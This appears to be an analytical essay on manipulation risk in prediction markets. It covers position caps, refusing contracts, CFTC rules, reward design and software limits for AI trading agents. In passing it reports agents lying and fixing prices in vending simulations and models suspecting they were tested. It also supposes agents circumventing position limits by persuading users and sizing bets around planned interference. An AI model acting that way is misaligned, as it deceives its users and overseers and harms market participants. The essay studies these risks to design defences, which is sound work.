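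In their simulation, rewarding a software agent for each news report, instead of for new evidence, filled the record with repeated reports and raised the average number of wrongly settled contracts from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated world. The agents that lied and fixed prices in vending simulations are a closer parallel to agents that trade for profit, because they were instructed to make a profit.

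Agents trade badly, which is one reason to expect less trouble. Few investors will give large sums to agents that lose money, and this keeps positions small. But an agent doesn't need to forecast well to profit from influencing events. If someone did tamper with the Paris temperature sensor to win a bet, they didn't need to be good at predicting the weather. An action that raises an event's chance by D is worth ND however well the agent forecasts, and an agent that can't beat the market honestly has fewer other ways to make money.

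Agents may not trade badly for much longer, either. Turtel and colleagues estimated that their model would have earned $52 by betting one contract on each of 1,265 questions, even though its forecasts were less accurate than the market's. The models in Prediction Arena are now several generations old, and Tao and colleagues chose Gemini 3.8 Flash for its speed and low cost.

A better reason for optimism is that training can reinforce only what a model tries. Han and colleagues trained each model for eight days, on about 16,000 attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 influenced an event by chance, the model would have had only one or two chances to learn from it, and the reward would have looked much like the reward for a lucky bet. Longer training runs weaken this protection. It would also fail if the model already knew influence was possible and tried it on purpose, as a model that has read about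 match-fixing might.

Training models not to deceive or harm people may also keep them from influencing the events they bet on. The newer Claude models' lower rate of attacks is some evidence that this helps, but the improvement is hard to interpret because they suspected they were being tested. It's also unclear whether this restraint would last through long training on profit, which would reward deception or harm whenever it made money.

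None of the projects described here trained a model on live trading profit while giving it a way to affect events. Researchers could safely test whether such training teaches a model to influence events by training two copies of a model in a simulated market. Both copies would have the same tools, including a costly action that affects the outcomes of open questions but not settled ones. One copy would train on settled questions and the other on open ones. If only the copy trained on open questions learned to use the action, the difference would come from the reward and not from the model's earlier training.

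## Limits on positions, contracts and rewards

Exchanges can make influencing events less profitable by capping positions or refusing to list some contracts. A cap works if influence is expensive and the exchange counts all the positions one person controls. Refusing to list the contract is more reliable when influence is cheap. The developer of an AI agent can also reward the agent for something other than profit, but any reward for accurate forecasting gives the forecaster some stake in the outcome.

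### The largest safe position

A trader gains from influencing an event when ND > K, so an exchange can remove the gain by keeping every position below K/D. It can't know the cost and effect of every possible action, so a cautious exchange would set the cap at

lowest plausible cost of influence / largest plausible change in probability.

The table applies this formula to three events. The cost of the pitch is the smaller of the two bribes that prosecutors allege in the baseball case, and the other figures are illustrative.

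| Action | Lowest plausible cost | Change in probability | Largest safe position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The costly action in the earlier example | $15,000 | 50 points | 30,000 contracts |
| Rigging one pitch | $10,000 | 50 points | 20,000 contracts |
| Tampering with an unguarded gauge | $100 | 95 points | 105 contracts |

A cap of 105 contracts would probably make the market in the last row unviable, because nobody could win more than $105 by forecasting the weather well. The trader who bet on the Paris temperature held about 21,500 contracts, roughly 200 times that cap.

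The formula also assumes that influence has a minimum cost. If a trader can push slightly at little cost, a cap only limits the size of the push. In the earlier example with a quadratic cost, a trader with N contracts raises the event's chance by N/120,000. The cap of 30,000 contracts would still allow a profitable push of 25 percentage points, and limiting the push to one point would require a cap of 1,200.

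### Counting contracts instead of dollars

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) reports that PredictIt, an older American exchange, limited each trader to $3,500 per market as of 2025. If a limit like this caps the amount spent, it lets a trader buy the most contracts on long shots, because those contracts cost the least. The table assumes that each contract's price equals the event's true chance.

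| Price | Contracts that $3,500 buys | Gain from making the event certain |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 70,000 | $66,500 |
| $0.50 | 7,000 | $3,500 |
| $0.95 | 3,684 | $184 |

Margin loosens a dollar limit further if the limit counts only the trader's own money. With a 20% deposit, $3,500 would control 350,000 of the cheapest contracts. Lowenstein (2026) reports that the CFTC asked for comments in March 2026 on how margin rules should apply to prediction markets. A cap on the number of contracts avoids both problems, because a given number of contracts gives the trader the same stake however they paid for them.

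Newer exchanges allow far larger positions. Smart and colleagues report that these exchanges' limits vary by contract and in some cases reach millions of dollars. Kalshi announced in 2024 that it could handle single trades of up to $100 million, more than 28,000 times PredictIt's limit. That same year, Polymarket found that one French national had bet $45 million on Donald Trump.

One person can rarely do much to change a national election, but a very large position makes even a tiny change valuable. Raising a candidate's chance by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $7 to someone with 7,000 contracts and $100,000 to someone with 100 million. Limits that vary by contract make sense if the exchange bases them on how easily someone could influence the event. If it bases them on demand for trading, the most popular contracts will have the loosest limits, even if their outcomes are easy to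 influence.

### Several accounts, related contracts and cooperating agents

Suppose an exchange caps each account at 1,000 contracts. The $15,000 action is then worth only $500 to a trader with one account, far less than it costs. But a trader who controls 31 accounts gains $15,500 from the action, which is enough to pay for it.

The exchange can prevent this only if it knows who owns each account. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, reports that a new reporting regime will require American exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from January 29, 2027. This should make it easier to find accounts with the same owner, but it will help less when a trader recruits friends or uses an exchange abroad.

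A trader can also buy several contracts that depend on the same event. If an official's resignation would affect contracts on whether they leave by June, whether they leave by December and who replaces them, the resignation is worth

N₁D₁ + N₂D₂ + N₃D₃

to someone who holds all three. An exchange therefore needs to cap the total across related contracts. Even then, it won't see positions on other exchanges, bets with bookmakers or options on a company's shares.

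AI agents raise a further problem because one firm can run many copies of a model. Suppose 50 copies each hold 1,000 contracts, and influencing the event would cost $15,000 and add $500 to the value of each copy's position. A copy that maximises its own profit has no reason to do it. If the firm instead rewards every copy for the firm's total profit, each copy counts the full $25,000 gain and has a reason to act. A position cap should therefore apply to the firm's combined holdings, not to each agent's.

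If the copies can share the cost, they don't need a common reward, but they must agree on who pays. Copies of one model may find this easier than strangers would because they are likely to reason similarly, as in the cryptocurrency trial where many copies bought the same token at once.

### What caps cost in accuracy

A cap reduces the profit from research as well as from influence. A trader who discovers that a contract priced at $0.50 has a 60% chance of paying out expects to earn $0.10 per contract. Under a cap of 30,000 contracts, the discovery is worth at most $3,000, so nobody would spend $5,000 on the research. Macey and Enriques describe the losses of uninformed traders as a subsidy that pays for accurate prices, and caps limit how much of this subsidy a well-informed trader can collect.

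Position limits may reduce accuracy only slightly in practice. Smart and colleagues point out that much of the evidence for prediction markets' accuracy comes from exchanges with strict limits, such as PredictIt and the Iowa Electronic Markets. Many people with modest positions can evidently produce good forecasts, at least for elections, where polls and news are free. Limits probably reduce accuracy more on obscure questions that only a few people would pay to investigate.

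Caps can also make prices more accurate by limiting rich traders who are wrong. Smart and colleagues simulated an election market with one very rich trader whose valuation was biased. The trader moved the price in proportion to their share of the market's money, and the error lasted longer when other traders copied the market price or were slow to change their minds. The researchers suggest considering limits on trade sizes or budgets where exchanges can enforce them. Their simulated traders could move only the price, so the results don't show how well such limits prevent people from influencing outcomes.

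### Refusing contracts that invite interference

Macey and Enriques propose keeping "corruption-prone event contracts" off exchanges. They define these as contracts that pay out based on events that market participants can materially influence, either themselves or through people they can sway. The definition depends on who could influence the event, so it doesn't require proof that a trader intended to.

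Life insurance law is the model for these limits. Britain's Life Assurance Act of 1774 made a policy void if the buyer had no interest in the insured person's life. A wife's policy on her husband is genuine insurance because it offsets a loss she would suffer anyway if he died, which brings her stake in his death closer to zero. A stranger's policy is a wager that creates a stake and gives the stranger a reason to want the husband dead. The law applies before anyone is harmed, by making the wager unenforceable.

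Macey and Enriques would presume against listing contracts on single pitches or free throws, on words an executive might say, and on whether a named person will resign or attend an event. During one earnings call, the chief executive of a cryptocurrency exchange read aloud every word that people had bet he would say. Macey and Enriques also worry about contracts on website outages, flight delays and blackouts, which reward sabotage.

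They are less concerned about reality shows, because few people can rig the result and investigators could easily find out who did. They would allow contracts on the Federal Reserve's interest rates, even though a small committee sets them, because businesses need to hedge against rate changes. An exchange could also overcome the presumption with safeguards such as barring participants in the event from trading, verifying the result independently or limiting positions. A position limit below K/D can remove the profit from influencing the event, though it doesn't reduce anyone's control over it.

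The main alternative is to list such contracts and punish people who abuse them. Macey and Enriques cite Turk and colleagues' proposal to treat all outcome manipulation as a violation and enforce the rule aggressively. The case of George Santos, a former congressman, shows how heavy the penalties would have to be. He traded a Kalshi contract on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address, while posting misleading statements about his plans. In July, the CFTC ordered him to give up $17,569.98, fined him $17,500 and banned him from trading for three years.

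If the first sum was his profit, someone considering the same scheme would gain about $17,600 if they got away with it and lose $17,500 if they were caught. The money alone would deter them only if the chance of being caught were above about 50%. The trading ban and the embarrassment would also deter them, but few people would expect a chance that high of being caught for a single pitch in the dirt.

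Refusing a contract also has a drawback, which Macey and Enriques consider modest. That is easier to accept for a pitch, which hardly anyone outside the market needs forecast, than for an official's resignation or a candidate's withdrawal, which one person can decide and which can matter to a whole country. Traders may also move to an exchange that still offers the contract.

### What American rules require

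American exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". In March 2026, the CFTC's staff explained in Advisory 26-08 how they apply this requirement. They warned that a contract is at greater risk of manipulation if one person or a small group, such as referees, decides its outcome, according to JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. They expect exchanges to monitor trading in real time and investigate anything unusual. Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* adds that the staff singled out contracts on injuries, unsportsmanlike conduct and fights between players.

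The advisory sets out the staff's views and doesn't ban these contracts. Its attention to settlement sources, which Lowenstein also describes, matters as much as its warning about referees. Nobody controls the temperature in Paris, so a rule that covered only events under one person's control would have missed the suspected tampering there.

On June 12, 2026, the CFTC proposed changing a separate rule on contracts about sensitive subjects such as war, assassination and gaming. Cahill's *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that the proposal would replace outright bans on five kinds of contract with a review of whether each contract is in the public interest. The proposal favours sports contracts on combined results, such as a final score or a season's statistics, over those on one person's actions or pure chance. Davis Wright Tremaine's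 *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) notes that a contract must also pass the manipulation test, whatever the outcome of the review.

The CFTC approved the final rule on December 4, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The announcement didn't describe the rule's provisions, which may differ from those proposed in June.

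Reviewing contracts one by one will take a lot of work. Exchanges listed about 220 contracts in 2021 and more than 8,000 in May 2026 alone, according to CFTC figures that Macey and Enriques cite. If each took an hour to review, a month's contracts would occupy about 50 people full time. Many contracts differ only in their date or threshold, so reviewers could approve a whole series at once, but a settlement source that was safe for one city might not be safe for another.

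### Five rewards for the same bet

A developer can change an agent's reward for its results without changing the market's rules. Suppose two agents have accounts of $10,000 and $1 million. Each believes an event has a 10% chance and spends 5% of its account on contracts at $0.05. The smaller agent then holds 10,000 contracts and the larger one holds 1 million. The table shows how much higher each agent's reward is if the event happens than if it doesn't, before any cost of influence.

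| Reward | $10,000 account | $1 million account |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in dollars | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Percentage return | 100 points | 100 points |
| Logarithm of wealth | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Profit, cut off at $1,000 either way | $1,500 | $2,000 |
| Brier score for a 10% forecast | 0.80 worse | 0.80 worse |

Under percentage return, log wealth or the Brier score, the value of changing the outcome doesn't depend on account size. But account size still matters if the agent pays for the action from its account. A $15,000 action would cost the larger agent 1.5% of its account for a gain of 100%, while the smaller agent couldn't afford it. Dividing profit by account size also divides the cost by account size, so the break-even condition is still ND > K.

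The division does help if the developer subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward. If the reward is percentage return, a penalty equal to a 150% loss would make this action unprofitable for both agents. If the reward is profit in dollars, a $15,000 penalty would deter only the smaller one. The developer would still have to detect the action to penalise it.

Log wealth also discourages reckless bets, because losing everything counts as infinitely bad. An agent that maximises its average percentage return would put its whole account into the contract that looked cheapest relative to its chance of paying out, whereas one that maximises log wealth would bet about 5% in this example. However, an agent rewarded by log wealth has a very strong incentive to make an oversized bet pay out. If it had put half its account into these contracts, the event would be worth 3.04 to it instead of 0.72, and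 this value grows without limit as the share approaches 100%.

Cutting off profits and losses at $1,000 limits what an agent can gain by changing the outcome to $2,000, even if it holds a billion contracts. But the cutoff can hide the cost of influence. Suppose the larger agent spends $15,000 to make the event happen. Its profit falls from $950,000 to $935,000, but both count as $1,000, so the action appears free. The developer has to apply the cutoff first and subtract the cost afterwards. Cutting off losses also removes the agent's incentive to keep a $1,000 loss from growing to $50,000.

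The cutoff must also apply to total profit over a long period. If it applies to each trade, an agent can split one large position into many small trades and collect up to $1,000 on each.

The Brier score is the only reward in the table that discourages the agents from causing this unlikely event. Its main drawback for a trading firm is that a model trained on it doesn't learn how much to buy. A firm could use the Brier score to train a forecasting model and have a separate program place the bets.

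A reward that pays for accuracy cannot leave a forecaster completely indifferent to the outcome. If each forecast earned the same amount whether or not the event happened, the forecaster could pick the one with the highest payment, regardless of what they believed. Whoever designs the reward can still choose which outcome the forecaster prefers.

### Forecasters who want what the client wants

Shi and colleagues call payments to a forecaster principal-aligned if they never give the forecaster a reason to harm the principal, the person who pays. They characterise all the proper scoring rules that qualify. When the principal wants a yes-or-no event to happen, the rule must pay the forecaster at least as much if it happens as if it doesn't, whatever the forecaster reports.

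The ordinary Brier score fails this test. A forecaster who gives a project a 5% chance of success scores 0.9 points better if it fails, and so gains from sabotage. Suppose the client adds a bonus of one point whenever the project succeeds. A forecaster who reports r now has a stake of

(2r − 1) + 1 = 2r

points in its success, which is never negative. Honest reporting is still best, because the bonus doesn't depend on the report. If q is the project's true chance, an honest forecaster expects q² points in total, so they never gain by lowering that chance.

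Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, apply the same idea to workers who predict how long their own tasks will take. Suppose a worker loses points equal to the squared error of the prediction. A worker who predicted eight days and could finish in five does better to stall for three days, which avoids a loss of nine points. Bacon and colleagues derive a family of rules that prevents this. For a task that takes at most ten days, one such rule pays

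−20t + 2tx − x²

points, where x is the predicted time and t is the actual time. The honest average is still the best prediction. The same worker now earns −84 points by finishing in five days and −96 by stalling until the eighth, so stalling costs 12 points. A fixed payment can make the totals positive without changing either incentive.

These rules become expensive when a client consults many forecasters. Hanson's market instead pays traders for improving on the previous probability. Under the Brier rule, it costs at most 0.25 points if it starts at 50%, however many people trade. But a trader who lowers the market's probability that a project will succeed from 90% to 40% ends up one point better off if the project fails than if it succeeds. For a trader who lowers it from 100% to 0%, the difference is two points.

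A success bonus of two points for every trader would remove all these incentives to sabotage the project. Each trader needs a separate bonus, because one trader's bonus doesn't deter another from sabotage. With 100 traders, the client would pay 200 points if the project succeeded. A cleverer scheme might cost less, but Shi and colleagues prove that in the worst case the cost still grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

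*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) reaches a similar result for experts who recommend a decision. The right payment amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the client's project, and no expert may bet against the project. The drawback is that even experts whose information turns out to be useless expect to be paid.

A public exchange can't use this solution, because every "yes" contract needs someone to hold the "no" side. Outside forecasters and the public also have no single principal whose wishes determine which actions are harmful. The approach suits a company that knows what it wants from a project and rewards its own forecasters, whether employees or AI systems. It doesn't help if the client wants no interference in either direction, as with a contract on a court's verdict.

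### Limits outside the language model

A firm that uses a language model to trade can put the limits on its positions in ordinary software that the model can't override. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes such a system, called Raven-Agent. The model estimates each event's probability, and a separate program chooses up to four contracts at a time by their expected return per month. The program then spends

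¼ × (p − c)/(1 − c) × the account

on each one, where p is the model's probability and c is the price. This is a quarter of the Kelly bet, the amount that maximises the average growth of log wealth when p is correct. Betting a quarter of it leaves room for errors in the model's forecasts.

The program also enforces five fixed limits. It caps the size of each trade, the total of all open positions, and the total held in related contracts about the same event. It sells any position that has lost more than a set share of its cost, and it stops opening positions when the value of the whole account has fallen too far.

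*Beyond Forecasting* tested the system by replaying recorded Polymarket decisions, using the same forecasts for every trading rule. Raven-Agent earned 15.9% on the money it bet. Betting $10 on every contract that looked cheap lost 10.7%, and betting more on those that looked cheapest lost 55.5%. The replay covered only 42 Raven-Agent trades, so much of the profit may be due to luck. There is stronger evidence for putting the limits in software. In the Prediction Arena trial, models often didn't follow the advice about risk in their instructions, but they couldn't exceed the built-in cap on each market.

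The limit on related contracts is especially useful against influence because it caps the agent's total stake in an event. But the formula for sizing bets has a weakness, which is that it relies on the model's own probability. Suppose a contract costs $0.05 and the account holds $10,000. If the model gives the event a 10% chance, the program buys about 2,600 contracts. If the model plans to raise the chance to 55% and honestly reports that number, the program buys about 26,000. The formula treats a confident forecast and a plan to interfere the same way, so only the fixed limits stop the program from giving the largest positions to a model that intends to interfere.

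Even under a strict limit, the agent has a reason to influence the event, because any position is worth more if the event goes the agent's way. For a person, the effort and the risk of punishment usually outweigh a small gain, but an AI agent may be able to send an email for less than a cent. If the email raises the event's chance by one percentage point, the expected gain on a single contract covers the cost of sending it.

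An agent good at finding such opportunities would also gain from getting around the limit, for example by persuading its user to raise it or open another account. A firm can reduce both risks by giving the trading system no way to contact people or change settlement sources. Prediction Arena used this arrangement, but a firm that also wants its agent to do other work may not accept it.
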